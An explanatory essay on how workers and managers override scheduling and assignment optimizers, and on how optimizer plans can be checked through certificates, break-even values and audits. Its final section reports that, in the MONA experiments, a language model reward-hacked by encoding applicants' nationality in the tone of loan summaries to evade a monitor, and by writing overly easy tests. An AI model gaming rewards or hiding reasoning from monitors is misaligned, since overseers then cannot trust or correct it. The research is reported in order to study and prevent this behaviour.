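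Many of their reasons concerned gaps or errors in the model. Trainers had advised one manager to enter only a few simple rules because extra rules would make the computer's task harder, and she later complained that there were too few. She also said that half of the staff information did not match reality. Another manager rearranged shifts so that experienced permanent nurses could supervise agency staff, a need the program did not take into account. The program had no measure of what patients needed, so it could not reduce staffing when patients went home for a while. It also had no information about which colleagues should not work together.

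The software also changed how nurses made requests. They used to sit down together to negotiate who got what, but now they could see only their own shifts and requests online. One manager said the requests now arrived independently and made no sense when he put them together. Uhde and colleagues later recommended the kind of conversation that the software had removed.

But managers may have made some edits to restore their control rather than to correct the roster, so an edit doesn't prove that the program was wrong. Jobson found that deciding who worked when was vital to ward managers' authority, and that they resisted technology that threatened it.

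Handmade rosters can also favour staff over patients. Soomro, Ahmed and colleagues (2018), in *Critical success factors in implementing an e-rostering system in a healthcare organisation*, studied a British hospital trust that had replaced paper rosters with software. Ward managers had made the paper rosters to please staff rather than to meet demand, so some wards had too many nurses at quiet times and too few at busy ones. This account comes from interviews with 15 people and from the observations of a researcher who had helped to introduce the software, so it may be biased towards the new system. Still, nurses who remember the old rosters as fair may be remembering a time when managers granted more of their wishes and patients were worse off.

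Clearer policies would help separate good edits from bad ones. Emmanuel cites a review of 27 British hospital roster policies, many of which called for fair and safe rosters, but none of which defined either word. Whoever sets up the software must then choose a definition, and a manager who dislikes the result can reasonably claim to be following the policy. Emmanuel also cites a 2007 estimate that hospitals had adopted only 30% of the nurse scheduling systems described in research articles. One explanation in the literature is that researchers' models leave out the messy and often political rules that govern real rosters.

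Edits continue even after managers have approved a roster. *Evaluation of the Implementation Process of E-Rostering System In Letterkenny University Hospital* (Hasson, Slater and colleagues, 2018) examined three units of an Irish hospital over two years. The supplier expected the program to fill about 60% of a typical roster, but in the emergency department it never filled more than 38% and sometimes filled none. The children's ward didn't use automatic scheduling at all, because its nurses chose most of their own shifts. Fewer than a third of the staff invited to take a survey responded. About half of the 203 who did felt that the system did not work well in the hospital. Complaints included poor allocation of shifts and limits on requests.

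On average, between 16% and 25% of each unit's roster changed after approval. Staff told the researchers informally that many of these changes were swaps to fit work around their private lives, which can happen with any roster. The software recorded how much changed but not why, so the hospital could not use the changes to learn which rules or facts its program lacked.

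## When workers override an optimizer, who is right?

Roster changes like those at the Irish hospital are *overrides*, in which a worker or manager departs from what an optimizer prescribed. Warehouses and shops are good places to study them, because people there make the same kind of decision thousands of times and the firm can count the seconds, boxes or sales that result.

Sun and colleagues (2022), in *Predicting Human Discretion to Adjust Algorithmic Prescription*, studied packers in the warehouses of the Chinese online retailer Alibaba. For each order, an algorithm prescribes which items go into which box and in what sequence, to waste as little box space as possible. The packers departed from these instructions for 5.8% of packages.

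### Two reasons to pick another box

Sun and colleagues divide the departures into two types. In an *information deviation*, the packer has information the algorithm lacks and has a better solution. In the main example from *The Best Decisions Are Not the Best Advice* (2022), the algorithm treats items that can be folded or squeezed, such as down jackets, as rigid, so packers could fit some orders into smaller boxes than it recommended.

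In a *complexity deviation*, the packer dislikes the instruction, can't carry it out exactly, or chooses not to. Fitting a dozen items into a box with almost no room to spare is hard, so a packer may use a larger box instead. Sun and colleagues suspect packers do this to save effort, even though the firm loses time and money.

A simple count of overrides doesn't distinguish the jacket from the puzzle, but they call for different remedies. The packer who uses a smaller box improves on the algorithm's choice by its own measure, and Alibaba could respond by recording which items fold. The packer who uses a larger box does worse by that measure but may still be right, because an algorithm that minimizes only box space may ignore the work of packing. Overall, though, Sun and colleagues found that overrides increased packing time and made the warehouses less efficient.

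### Instructions that allow for refusal

Sun and colleagues then built an algorithm designed to account for some packers disobeying instructions. It uses machine learning to predict which packages they are likely to move to a larger box, and changes the instructions for those packages in advance. In a large field experiment, they randomly assigned orders to this algorithm or to Alibaba's original one. Among the targeted packages, the share that packers switched to a larger box fell from 29.5% to 23.8%, and average packing time fell by 4.5%.

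The drop in switching is a weaker result than the saving in time. If the new instruction already prescribes a roomier box, a packer who wants one no longer has to override it, so the override rate can fall without anyone becoming more willing to follow instructions.

Prescribing what looks like the worse box can save money. Suppose, using invented costs, that an order costs 10 to pack in a small box, 12 in a large one, and 18 if the packer tries the small box, gives up and starts again. If packers give up 5% of the time, the instruction to use the small box costs 10.4 on average, which is better than 12. If they give up 30% of the time, about the rate for Alibaba's targeted packages, it costs 12.4, and the firm should prescribe the large box. The two instructions cost the same if packers give up 25% of the time.

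Adjusting a box-packing algorithm to suit a reluctant packer harms nobody else, but doing the same with a ward's roster would shift unwanted work to another nurse. If nurse C swapped out of every night shift and nurse A never complained, a program that predicted refusals would learn to give the nights to A. Its data would be accurate and its rosters would need fewer changes, but it would penalize A for cooperating. The nurses may well not want compliance to count this way, and a steadily falling override rate would not reveal the problem.

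### When the advice costs the driver a fare

A packer who follows an instruction risks little more than some effort, but a ride-hailing driver can lose income. In *Algorithm Aversion*, Liu, Tang and colleagues (2023) studied a large Asian platform that tries to make the whole system more efficient by advising idle drivers where to go next. They point out that algorithms with system-wide objectives can confuse users and give them incentives to go against the plan, which makes them less likely to adopt the algorithms.

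Suppose ten drivers are waiting at a station where nine passengers will want a ride in the next half hour. In a suburb with no drivers, there is a 50% chance that one passenger will want a ride. If all ten drivers stay, they serve nine passengers, and each driver has a 90% chance of a fare. If one follows the optimizer's advice to go to the suburb, the expected number of rides rises to 9.5 and the nine who stay are all sure of a fare. But the driver who goes has only a 50% chance. The advice is good for passengers and the other nine drivers, but the tenth driver is right to think it a bad deal.

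Liu and colleagues found that drivers were less likely to follow a recommendation when it conflicted with their own experience of that place at that time, or when other drivers were doing something else. In the example, both would discourage the tenth driver, who remembers empty evenings in the suburb and can see nine colleagues staying put. But the suburb needs a driver because nobody else is going there.

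The same memories and nine colleagues would also put the driver off if the forecast for the suburb were wrong. One driver can't tell from a single empty evening whether the true chance was 50% or 10%, but fifty drivers who pooled their experiences could. Lee, Kusbit and colleagues (2015) found that Uber and Lyft drivers used online forums to help each other make sense of the algorithms that assigned and evaluated their work.

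Drivers who override the advice for this reason fit neither of Sun and colleagues' types. They may know nothing that the algorithm doesn't, and the instruction isn't hard to carry out. A better explanation alone wouldn't change the driver's 50% chance, but the platform could pay for the trip to the suburb or rotate who goes.

### What shop workers add to the forecast

In *When Will Workers Follow an Algorithm?*, Kawaguchi (2019) tested an algorithm that chooses which drinks to stock in vending machines. On average, workers were reluctant to follow it, but they became more willing once it took their own sales forecasts into account.

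This has three possible explanations. A worker might know that the office beside a machine is about to close, so the worker's forecast improves the advice. The forecast might also only move the advice closer to what the worker would have done anyway, or the worker might like being consulted. Only in the first case was the earlier reluctance a sign of missing data.

The workers also chose where to use the algorithm. They tended to avoid it on high-traffic machines and try it on machines with volatile sales. A firm that judged the algorithm only by the machines where workers had followed it would therefore learn little about the busiest ones. Kawaguchi stresses the gap between an algorithm's nominal performance and its actual performance when workers use it.

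Other overrides lean consistently in one direction. In a study described by the Bauer Human-Centered AI Lab (2022), store managers who received automatic restocking recommendations put off orders that the system recommended and rushed to place orders that it didn't. When they followed a recommendation to order, they tended to increase the quantity.

The researchers blame behavioural biases, and the bad timing does look like one. But managers could also be ordering more because they have a different objective. Suppose the system orders enough stock to meet demand in 80% of weeks. In the standard model, this is the best policy if missing a sale costs four times as much as having one item left over. A manager who always raises the order to cover 90% of weeks is behaving as if a missed sale cost nine times as much. The manager may be too nervous about angry customers, or head office may never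 have counted the customers who don't come back. The firm can investigate what an empty shelf costs, which is more useful than arguing about whether managers should obey.

Firms often let managers override decision tools because managers may have information the tools lack. Kesavan and Kushwaha tested this policy at a car parts retailer in *Field Experiment on the Profit Implications of Merchants' Discretionary Power* (2020). According to *The Best Decisions Are Not the Best Advice*, the merchants' changes to demand forecasts could raise or lower profits. Always allowing or always forbidding overrides would therefore sacrifice some profit.

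### Taking the manager out

The clearest test of what managers know comes from Peru's environmental enforcement agency, where legal analysts handle cases against companies accused of breaking environmental rules. *Automated Assignment and Bureaucrat Productivity* (Ferreira and Cermeño León, 2026) compared analysts whose managers chose their cases with analysts who received a list from an optimizer. The experiment covered 95 analysts and 1,405 cases in the second half of 2023.

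The optimizer was designed to complete as many cases as possible within each analyst's capacity, prioritize cases at risk of expiring, and even out workloads. It first drew up a list of cases for every analyst. The protocol then called for erasing the lists of a randomly chosen group, whose managers distributed those cases as they saw fit. Both methods therefore drew on the same pool of work.

Analysts with lists from the optimizer were about 5 percentage points less likely to finish a case by the end of the year. Without adjustments, analysts finished 44.1% of cases on time in the managers' group and 37.8% in the optimizer's group.

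Ferreira and Cermeño León think the managers did better because they matched people to cases. In the managers' group, experienced analysts were about 15 points more likely than others to get a complex case. In the optimizer's group, the difference was only 3 points and not statistically significant. The optimizer's lists lowered timely completion by 9 to 10 points for complex cases, but by less than 1 point for simple ones.

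The optimizer had no way to make such matches. It estimated how long a case would take from the case alone, ignoring the analyst's skill. When the agency ran it, 34 of the analysts had not yet been hired, and the agency later gave their lists to whoever arrived. The optimizer's model included no penalty for giving a hard case to a newcomer. A newcomer who asked why they had received such a case could have been told, accurately, that moving it would make the workloads less equal.

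These results are only suggestive. The 5-point loss depends on adjusting for differences between cases and analysts, and a test that randomly reshuffled the assignments gave a p-value of 0.07. The difference between complex and simple cases is also only weakly significant, and another analysis in the same study found no significant difference. Managers had fewer analysts to assign than usual, which may have let them take more care. But the researchers found no sign that faster work was worse, since fines and appeals were similar in both groups.

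The optimizer also suggested completion dates, which the researchers displayed for some cases in both groups. Showing the dates raised timely completion by about 4 points overall. The gain was 5.3 points when managers had chosen the cases and 0.5 points when the optimizer had, although this difference could be due to chance. An agency could therefore keep the optimizer's scheduling and still leave the matching to managers.

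After the random draw, the agency moved about 6% of the original cases to different analysts and substantially altered some of the optimizer's lists. But the experiment did not test a system in which managers receive recommendations and can override them, and Ferreira and Cermeño León caution that such a system might give different results. If managers in such a system kept moving complex cases from newcomers to experienced analysts, the agency could also learn from those edits which fact its optimizer lacked.

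### Pickers who believed an algorithm was in charge

People sometimes find an algorithm's assignments fairer than a manager's and work harder as a result, which was one reason to expect the Peruvian optimizer to succeed. UCLA Anderson Review's *Startling Productivity Leap* describes the best-known evidence, an experiment by Bai, Dai and colleagues in an Alibaba warehouse in 2019. The 50 participants were pickers, who collect ordered goods from the shelves. Half received each list of items from a manager, while the other half scanned a barcode and saw it on a device.

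The pickers who scanned the barcode were 17.9% more productive, or 15.6% after adjusting for factors such as workload and time of day. They also thought the process was fairer, and the gains were largest among those who cared most about fairness. A second field experiment had similar results, as did online studies in which Americans imagined being pickers.

In fact, an algorithm had set the work in both groups, and the lists were equally difficult. The pickers were responding to who they thought was in charge, and perhaps also to dealing with a person at each handover. In Peru, the assignments themselves changed, which may be why any effect on morale did not keep productivity from falling.

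The warehouse result suggests that employers should be wary of treating cheerful compliance as approval of the plan. The pickers' ratings differed even though the same kind of algorithm had produced every list. The barcode would probably have made the lists seem fairer even if the algorithm's objective had been badly wrong.

### Amazon's managers and the off switch

In July 2026, Business Insider reported that warehouse managers at Amazon were resisting software that directs where they put their staff. Shopifreaks' *Amazon is testing software that automatically reshuffles warehouse workers in real time* (2026) describes one of the tools, Full Facility Load Balancing. The tool rechecks staffing about every three minutes and flags workers to move from overstaffed spots to busier ones. Internal documents projected savings of nearly 7 million labour hours and $193 million a year. Amazon disputes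 these figures and says they came from hypothetical models.

IT之家's *亚马逊仓库自动化遇阻* (2026), a Chinese account of the report, describes managers ignoring recommendations, asking engineers to switch off the automation and exploiting loopholes in the rules. Amazon's documents also mention overstaffing and edits to time records that hid hours of work. Soon after Amazon first tested enforcement, one manager asked for it to be turned off at once and promised to explain later. A product manager agreed within minutes to suspend it.

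Some of the managers' reasons resemble the folded jacket example. They said the software overreacted to brief dips in the number of packages and pulled people away from urgent work. One asked whether the software understood that Henry, who is 6 foot 3 and weighs 250 pounds, is "way better at chasing" than Henrietta, who is 67, less than 5 feet tall and under 100 pounds. The Peruvian optimizer also failed to account for which workers were better at which tasks.

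Other complaints were about plain malfunctions. Workers couldn't take on new tasks while two systems synchronized, and one manager said automatic moves left packages circling the building instead of going through the first time.

Some managers also wanted to protect their own part of the warehouse, as the driver at the station protects a fare. According to BGR's *Amazon's AI Warehouses Are Struggling With A Real Human Problem*, they particularly distrusted recommendations that seemed to leave their area short of people. From inside one area, a manager can't see whether a reassigned worker will do more good elsewhere. Shopifreaks' *Amazon warehouse managers don't like an algorithm dictating their jobs* (2026) adds that Amazon still holds managers accountable for the software's decisions, which gives them another reason to keep spare staff.

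One of Amazon's planning documents, by contrast, stated that "Hard enforcement is the end goal for 2026", and the company's measures of success included fewer manual changes by managers. Amazon told Business Insider that the premise of the story was wrong. It said it was testing the tools at a few American sites, that managers still made the final decisions, and that the messages came from a few managers in a channel meant for feedback on the pilot.

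IT之家 reports that one document argued Amazon could not truly measure the algorithm's accuracy without enforcing its recommendations. This is partly right, because when a manager overrides a recommendation, Amazon can't see how it would have turned out. But if Amazon enforced every recommendation, it couldn't tell whether the managers' plans would have worked better. To compare the two, Amazon would have to enforce the recommendations on randomly chosen shifts and let managers decide on the others.

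The hidden hours are a separate problem because they make the software's data about the warehouse less accurate. Its later recommendations then get worse, which gives managers more reason to ignore them. An open override at least leaves a record that someone disagreed. Strict enforcement could lead to more false time records, since managers who can't refuse a recommendation can still falsify the data behind it.

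### What an override rate leaves out

Imagine two warehouses that each issue 1,000 packing instructions. Packers in both override 60 of them, close to the rate at Alibaba.

| | First warehouse | Second warehouse |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong instructions | 40 | 80 |
| Wrong instructions that packers override | 24 | 54 |
| Right instructions that packers override | 36 | 6 |
| Share of overrides that are justified | 40% | 90% |
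| Wrong instructions that packers follow | 16 | 26 |

The second warehouse has twice as many bad instructions as the first, and its packers are much better at spotting them, but both report an override rate of 6%. A third warehouse that banned overrides would report 0%, and its packers would follow every bad instruction.

The override rate is more informative when the firm breaks it down by product, worker and type of order. If packers keep choosing a smaller box than the optimizer did for the same product, its recorded dimensions are probably wrong or it folds. If one packer overrides everything and colleagues with the same orders don't, the packer's habits are a more likely cause. If workers consistently increase the optimizer's restocking orders, that suggests a disagreement about costs. Each pattern gives the firm something specific to check, but none proves that the optimizer is misspecified.

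Comparing overridden cases with the rest can mislead. Suppose packages take 80 seconds when packers override the instruction and 60 seconds when they don't. Overrides could still save time if packers mostly use them for awkward packages. If those packages would have taken 90 seconds under the original instruction, each override saves 10 seconds. To find out, the firm could have packers request overrides and grant half of the requests at random. The difference in average packing time between granted and refused requests would show how much the overrides helped. The firm should also look separately at requests for smaller and larger boxes, because a gain on one could hide a loss on the other.

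Judging an override also requires measuring the right outcome. *Profit Implications of Judgmental Adjustments to Forecast Inputs*, a large field experiment, supports an older finding that better forecasts don't necessarily bring higher profits. An override that makes a forecast more accurate may therefore earn the firm nothing. When an optimizer serves a group, the measurement must also include the people the override affects elsewhere. A manager who keeps two extra workers will see output rise in their own area, but not the loss in the area that needed those workers.

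Field experiments on these questions are still fairly rare. *Introduction to the Special Issue on the Human-Algorithm Connection* counts field experiments in only eight of the 39 papers chosen for that issue of *Management Science*.

A lottery would also be hard to defend where refusing an override could lead to a death, as in ambulance dispatch. A service could instead ask dispatchers for a brief reason, such as a crew's broken equipment, whenever they reject a suggestion, and check later whether the reason was true. If it was, the service should correct the crew's record, because the optimizer will otherwise suggest the same crew for the next call.

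## What does an accurate explanation prove, and what does it leave open?

If a dispatcher rejects the optimizer's suggestion because of a crew's equipment, the ambulance service can check that equipment. It also needs a way to check the reasons given for the optimizer's plans. The software that explains a plan is often separate from the optimizer that made it, so it can give a plausible reason that had no effect on the plan.

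Khan (2026) argues in *Why Not?* that every explanation should be a *certificate*, a small set of constraints or values, taken from the optimizer's own model, that anyone with the model can check. Khan's examples involve satellites that photograph places on request. When an operator asks why the schedule leaves out an image, the answer should cite only constraints that actually keep it out.

### Finding the constraints that block a request

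If no plan can include what a person asked for, the certificate is a *minimal infeasible subset* of the constraints. No plan can satisfy the whole set, but as with the parent's dinner and match, removing any one member resolves the conflict. Khan's program finds a minimal infeasible subset by deletion:

1. Add the request to the model as a constraint, and confirm that no plan now satisfies everything.
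2. Take out one constraint and check whether any plan satisfies the rest.
3. If there is still no such plan, leave the constraint out for good, because the conflict doesn't depend on it. If there is one, put the constraint back.
4. Repeat this for every other constraint. Those that remain form a minimal infeasible subset.

This procedure would find no conflict in Nurse A's request for days, because the ward could grant it without breaking any rule, at a total of 16. *Exploiting Constraint Reasoning to Build Graphical Explanations for Mixed-Integer Linear Programming* (Lera-Leri, Bistaffa and colleagues, 2025) presents a method called X-MILP that handles such requests by adding a constraint that the new plan must score at least as well as the original. On the ward, this means a total of no more than 10, and deletion then works as follows.

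| Constraint taken out | Can a roster satisfy the rest? | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Days need a nurse | No, the lowest total is 16 | Leave out |
| Evenings need a nurse | No, the lowest total is 14 | Leave out |
| Nights need a nurse | Yes, with a total of 6 | Put back |
| Each nurse works exactly one shift | Yes, if A works both days and nights | Put back |
| The total is at most 10 | Yes | Put back |
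| A works days | Yes, the current roster does | Put back |

Four constraints remain, and they can't all be met: somebody has to work nights, each nurse works one shift, A works days, and the total stays at 10.

X-MILP has three possible results. If the conflict doesn't involve the limit on the total, the request is impossible. If it does, the request is possible but makes the plan worse. If there is no conflict, a plan that meets the request is as good as the original, and A could have days without making the group worse off.

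Lera-Leri and colleagues leave out how much worse the alternative would be, because research on explanation suggests that people don't want numerical comparisons. But A needs that number to judge the trade-off. The same four constraints would conflict even if giving A days raised the total by only 1, to 11, and the nurses might well accept that to spare A a month of nights. Solving the problem again with A on days would give the new total.

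A request can also have several minimal conflicts, and the solver reports only one. In tests on standard scheduling and auction problems, a commercial solver found a conflict of the smallest possible size in about 70% of cases. For the scheduling problems, finding a conflict took a median of 3.3 seconds, compared with 31.2 seconds for finding the plan. For some auctions, finding a conflict took about nine minutes on average.

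### A test on three satellites

Khan tested certificates on a schedule with three satellites, ten requested images and one ground station, which only one of the satellites could reach. The best schedule included one image. Two more were possible but were left out in favor of more valuable work, and seven were impossible. Khan checked the 15 constraints listed in the certificates for those seven and found that each was a real constraint of the model and necessary to the conflict. Together, the constraints in each certificate were enough to rule out the image.

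Khan also built an explanation program of the more common kind, which inspects the finished schedule and has no access to the solver. For two of the seven images (29%), it gave lack of contact with the ground station as the cause, although full storage would have ruled out the image anyway. An operator who believed it might arrange an expensive extra contact that would not make the image possible. For three other images, full storage ruled out one satellite and lack of contact ruled out the others, but the program reported only the lack of contact.

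This is one small test by Khan, who works for a company, Serana AI, and designed the schedule to produce these conflicts. Khan also used the certificates as the answer key for marking the separate program. A correct deletion algorithm will always pass the 15 checks, so the perfect score mainly confirms that the code works. Khan did not test the certificates on satellite operators.

When a request is possible but would displace other orders, Khan's certificates list those orders. The program then removes from the list any order that could stay alongside the new one. Taken literally, this rule can empty the list. If a satellite has room for two images and a third takes one of the places, either of the original two could stay, so the rule removes both from the list even though one has to go. Someone with an odd assignment needs to know who would lose, so a certificate for a shared plan should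 keep such alternatives on the list.

### Putting a certificate into words

A list of constraints can be hard to read, so in *Constraint Reasoning and Large Language Models Join Forces*, Lera-Leri, Bistaffa and colleagues (2026) give a language model X-MILP's conflicts to work from. In one of their examples, a student asks why a three-year degree plan puts Programming Fundamentals in semester 2 and not semester 4. The course has to come before one of two spring-only courses, and one of those has to come before a compulsory autumn-only course. If Programming Fundamentals were in semester 4, the spring course would fall in semester 6, and the degree would end before the compulsory course ran again.

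Putting the course in semester 3 would have broken no rule and given an equally good plan, so X-MILP finds no conflict. But when a language model with only the plan and the data was asked why the course wasn't in semester 3, it answered that this would break the order of the prerequisites. The student would have been given a false reason for an arbitrary choice.

When Lera-Leri and colleagues gave GPT-4o the conflict as a plain list of constraints, its explanations included 64% of the reasons for degree plans and 69% for project schedules. When they also marked which constraints were connected, the figures rose to 84% and 85%. Every constraint in a minimal conflict is necessary, so an explanation that omits one doesn't prove that the request is impossible. Newer models would probably omit fewer. The researchers have not yet studied whether students find the explanations useful.

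### What the proof takes for granted

Someone who has the model can check a certificate to rule out an invented reason. A nurse on the ward may need a union representative or an auditor to check it. But even a perfect certificate proves only that the plan is best under the program's objective and constraints.

If f is that objective and f* is the one the group wants, a plan can beat the foil under f and lose to it under f*. A's fourth month of nights was such a case if f is the month's total and f* is the heaviest accumulated burden. The plan's certificate would pass all of Khan's checks even though the plan gave A the wrong shift.

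The gap between the two totals is wide enough to allow for some error in the figures. Suppose the ward is confident that no roster's recorded total is off by more than *e*. The true total of the current roster is then at most 10 + *e*, and the true total with A on days is at least 16 − *e*, so the current roster is still better as long as *e* is less than 3. This only helps if f measures the right thing and is roughly accurate.

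Missing constraints are even harder to spot in a certificate. If nobody entered A's medical exemption, an auditor won't find it among the constraints the certificate cites, however carefully they check each one.

### When the author's beliefs are wrong

Mechergui and Sreedharan trace the gap between f and f* to what the person who wrote the objective believes about the system. They study systems that maximize a reward, a score for taking an action in a given situation. They describe an expectation as a set of situations and a limit on how often the system should bring them about. On the ward, the set might contain every situation in which a nurse has worked nights for more than three months in a row, and the limit might be zero.

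A reward is *human-sufficient* if, given its author's beliefs about the task, every course of action the author thinks the system might choose would meet all the author's expectations. A misspecified reward is human-sufficient but fails to meet those expectations in the real task. Suppose the ward manager thinks the program adds past burdens to each new month's scores. The manager would then think minimizing the monthly total was sufficient, expecting A's months of nights to raise A's scores until someone else got a turn. If the program actually starts afresh each month, the objective is misspecified.

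The ward could solve this by including past burdens in the objective. But Mechergui and Sreedharan prove that in some tasks, no reward is both human-sufficient and correctly specified. Suppose the supervisor who confuses the two switches thinks the green one is safe, when the red one is. Any reward that looks right to the supervisor must favour the green switch, which leads the machine to the unsafe state. A reward that favoured the red switch would produce the result the supervisor wants, but the supervisor would reject it.

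The proof assumes that the supervisor rewards the machine for pressing a switch. If the supervisor could instead reward it for reaching the safe state by either switch, a machine with an accurate model of the wiring would press the red one. This is a reason to ask people what outcomes they want, since their opinion of a formula depends on what they think the program will do with it.

Mechergui and Sreedharan's own program asks such questions. It uses the reward and a description of the author's beliefs to work out which situations the author might want to reach or avoid. If no plan can satisfy all these possible wishes, it asks about the ones in conflict, for example whether it needs to avoid a certain place. In small simulated worlds, it asked between 1.4 and 14.3 questions on average and never violated an expectation. A simplified version of an earlier method, which asks no questions, violated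 between about one and six expectations on average.

The program had an exact description of the author's beliefs, and its answers came from an answer key. Nurses would be less consistent than the key. Still, "May one nurse work nights for a whole year?" is much easier to answer than "Should the ward minimize the sum?"

### A test for each cause

A can't use a certificate to distinguish a legitimate trade-off from a plan built on bad inputs, so A needs other tests. The five possible causes of A's month of nights require different tests.

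| Possible cause | What would expose it | On the ward |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong data | The recorded figures, and the values at which they would change the plan | B's score for nights is a year old |
| A solver that stopped early | A bound that no plan can beat | The roster's total is 19, but the bound is 10 |
| A missing constraint or fact | A comparison of the program's rules with the adopted policy and staff records | A's exemption is in A's file but not in the program |
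| A wrong objective | Patterns over many months, compared with the adopted policy | A has worked nights every month since January |
| A legitimate trade-off | No single test, because the plan has to pass all the others | B confirms the score, and the nurses have agreed to minimize the sum |

### Which figures would change the plan?

Every nurse could check their own recorded scores, as B could check the 12. But people checking dozens of figures may miss the one that matters, and few could say whether a month of nights deserves a 12 or a 10.

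*Break-even values* make the task easier. A figure's break-even value is the value at which another plan becomes as good as the current one, if all the other figures are right. It is 6 for B's nights, as the case of the outdated record showed, and it can be calculated the same way for the other scores.

| Recorded score | The roster is no longer the best if the true score is |
|---|---|
| A, nights: 5 | above 11 |
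| B, days: 2 | above 8 |
| B, evenings: 7 | below 1 |
| B, nights: 12 | below 6 |
| C, evenings: 3 | above 9 |
| C, nights: 11 | below 5 |

The other three scores can't change the result unless they are negative, so nobody needs to check them.

Break-even values can also be checked by asking a question that a person can answer. The ward could ask B whether nights are at least as bad as evenings. If they are, and B's evening score of 7 is about right, the score for nights is above 6 and the roster stands. B doesn't have to defend the score of 12 or tell A why nights are hard.

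Several small errors can still combine to make the foil better than the current roster. If A's nights and B's nights should both score 8, neither score has crossed its own break-even value, but the foil then has the lower total, 12 against 13 for the current roster.

Khan proposes a method that handles several figures at once. It looks for changes that would get a rejected image into the schedule, such as accepting 28% cloud cover instead of 20%, and picks the combination that burdens the operator least. It considers only things the operator controls. To look for mistakes, a ward would instead need to weight each figure by how likely it is to be wrong. A year-old score would then come up before one that B confirmed last week.

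### Could there be a better plan?

To show that a solver didn't stop too early, the ward needs a *bound*, a total that no roster can go below. Anyone can work one out for the three nurses. The lowest scores for A, B and C are 1, 2 and 3, so no roster can total less than 6. Somebody also has to work nights, which adds at least 4 to that total if it is A, 10 if it is B and 8 if it is C. So no roster can total less than 10, and the current one totals exactly 10.

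A can also learn from this short argument, but not from the re-solve, that A has nights because nights add less to A's burden than they would to anyone else's. The roster with a total of 19, which came from letting the nurses choose in alphabetical order, fails the test by 9.

Many solvers produce a bound on the best possible score as they run. If a solver reaches its time limit with a plan that scores 1,030 and a bound of 1,000, the best plan can be at most 30 better. That may satisfy the hospital but not A, because two rosters with nearly the same total can put different people on nights.

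The bound also depends on the recorded scores. If B's true score of 4 were used, nights would add only 2 to B's burden, so the bound would fall to 8 and the roster would no longer match it.

### What repeated assignments can reveal

One month's roster is weak evidence about the objective. Six months of nights for the same nurse is stronger evidence, but what it shows depends on how the ward says it assigns nights. If the ward says it draws lots, the chance that A would get nights six times running is 1 in 729, and A should ask to see the draw. If the ward says it minimizes the monthly total, the program should give A nights every month as long as the scores don't change. The six months then show that the objective allows one nurse to get nights every time, and the nurses have to decide whether they want to allow that.

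Patterns can also point to bad data. If nurses whose scores are more than a year old get most of the unpopular shifts, the ward should update the scores before debating the objective. Finding such a pattern requires everyone's assignments and the dates of their records, and A normally has only A's own.

Judging an ambulance dispatch policy depends even more on records of many cases, since nobody can tell from a single call whether the policy prevents late arrivals. A service would have to compare waiting times and the number of late arrivals across thousands of calls under two policies.

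### Did the program follow the adopted policy?

Comparing a plan with the policy is difficult when each person sees only their own data. Grigoryan and Möller (2023), in *A Theory of Auditability for Allocation Mechanisms*, ask how many people would have to pool their information to detect a departure from an announced rule. A group detects a departure only if the rule could not have produced the group's results, whatever people outside the group had reported.

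Under some rules, whenever a mistake is made, two people can prove it by comparing their assignments. Suppose students choose schools in a fixed order that everyone knows. If the district departs from the rule, some student will have missed a school they preferred while a student further down the order got in.

Many American cities, including Boston, New York and Chicago, use a rule called *deferred acceptance*. Students apply to their first choice, and each school provisionally keeps the applicants with the highest priority. The rest apply to their next choice, where they may displace others. Some departures from this rule can't be detected without every applicant's information. Grigoryan and Möller prove this in *Auditability in School Choice* (2024) with a case in which everyone should get their first choice, but the district swaps two students' assignments. Both students would prefer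 to swap back, but they can't prove a mistake, because a single application from a third student could have set off a chain of rejections with the same result.

The ward's roster has a similar problem. A and B could rule out a direct swap by comparing scores, since their burdens now add up to 7 and would add up to 13 after the swap. But A could also get days if B moved to evenings and C to nights, and they would need C's scores to rule that out.

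Publishing a few figures can let students check their own assignments without seeing anyone else's application. In *cutoff* systems, each school announces the lowest priority score that earned a place. *Verifiable affirmative action in school admissions* (2025) describes how students then compare their own scores with the cutoffs to confirm that they are in the best school their scores allow. They still have to trust the published cutoffs.

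Schools and districts sometimes depart from their admissions policies. Grigoryan and Möller cite an audit of more than 18,200 elementary school admissions in Chicago for 2016–17, of which nearly 6,900 failed. Some principals had knowingly broken the rules. Many others didn't know all the rules, which were scattered across several places, and some failures may have been paperwork errors. In Boston, an error reported in 2020 had stopped students from applying to selective schools. A student's tutor found it, rather than the district's internal audit.

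This kind of test needs a policy definite enough to check. A could check little against the 27 British roster policies in Emmanuel's review, since none of them defined a fair roster. On a ward with such a policy, an auditor could show that the program minimized the sum, but not that anyone had adopted the sum as the aim.

### Allowing only steps that an overseer can judge

All these tests happen after the system has produced an odd plan. Another approach is to let the system take only steps whose value a person can judge in advance. In *MONA*, Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2025) developed a version of this for AI systems that learn by *reinforcement learning*, a form of trial and error guided by rewards. Such systems sometimes learn *reward hacking*, earning a high reward in a way their designers would not want. A hack may take several steps that each look harmless alone.

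In ordinary reinforcement learning, a system learns to choose the action that maximizes

reward now + expected sum of all later rewards.

MONA, short for Myopic Optimization with Non-myopic Approval, changes this to

reward now + overseer's approval.

The approval is the overseer's prediction of how useful the step will be later. Actual later outcomes don't affect the step's reward, so the system gains nothing by setting up a hack that would succeed later. It can still learn long plans, but only if the overseer understands why each step is useful.

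One experiment shows how an explanation can contain correct figures and still hide the real reason for a decision. A language model rewrote loan applications without the applicant's nationality, then approved or rejected each loan from the rewritten text. The researchers had designed the data so that nationality always predicted the right answer, while cash flow predicted it only 70% of the time. A monitor penalized any mention of nationality.

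With ordinary reinforcement learning, the model almost never triggered the monitor, yet it scored higher than is possible without using nationality. It had learned to signal nationality through the tone of the summary. When a Welsh applicant and an English applicant had identical finances, both summaries stated the income and expenses correctly, but only the English applicant's included a warning about how little money was left over. The model trained with MONA did not use nationality and scored about as well as is possible without it.

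In a second experiment, a model wrote tests for a program and then wrote the program. Ordinary training taught it to write tests that were too easy. The model trained with MONA earned less reward but wrote better programs, as the researchers confirmed with separate tests.

MONA does not prevent hacks that take a single step, such as writing a program that stores the expected answers to its tests. It also fails if approval depends on observed results. When the researchers based approval on the loan decision that a fixed copy of the model then made, the hidden signals of nationality came back.

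The main drawback of MONA is that the system can't learn good strategies that nobody understands. Farquhar and colleagues give the example of Move 37, which the program AlphaGo played against the champion Lee Sedol. Top players took it for a blunder and only later recognized it as brilliant. A human overseer would not have approved it in advance. The researchers advised against training the systems of early 2025 with MONA, both because of this drawback and because the risks from AI systems were still limited then. Systems have become far more capable since, which strengthens the case for using MONA.

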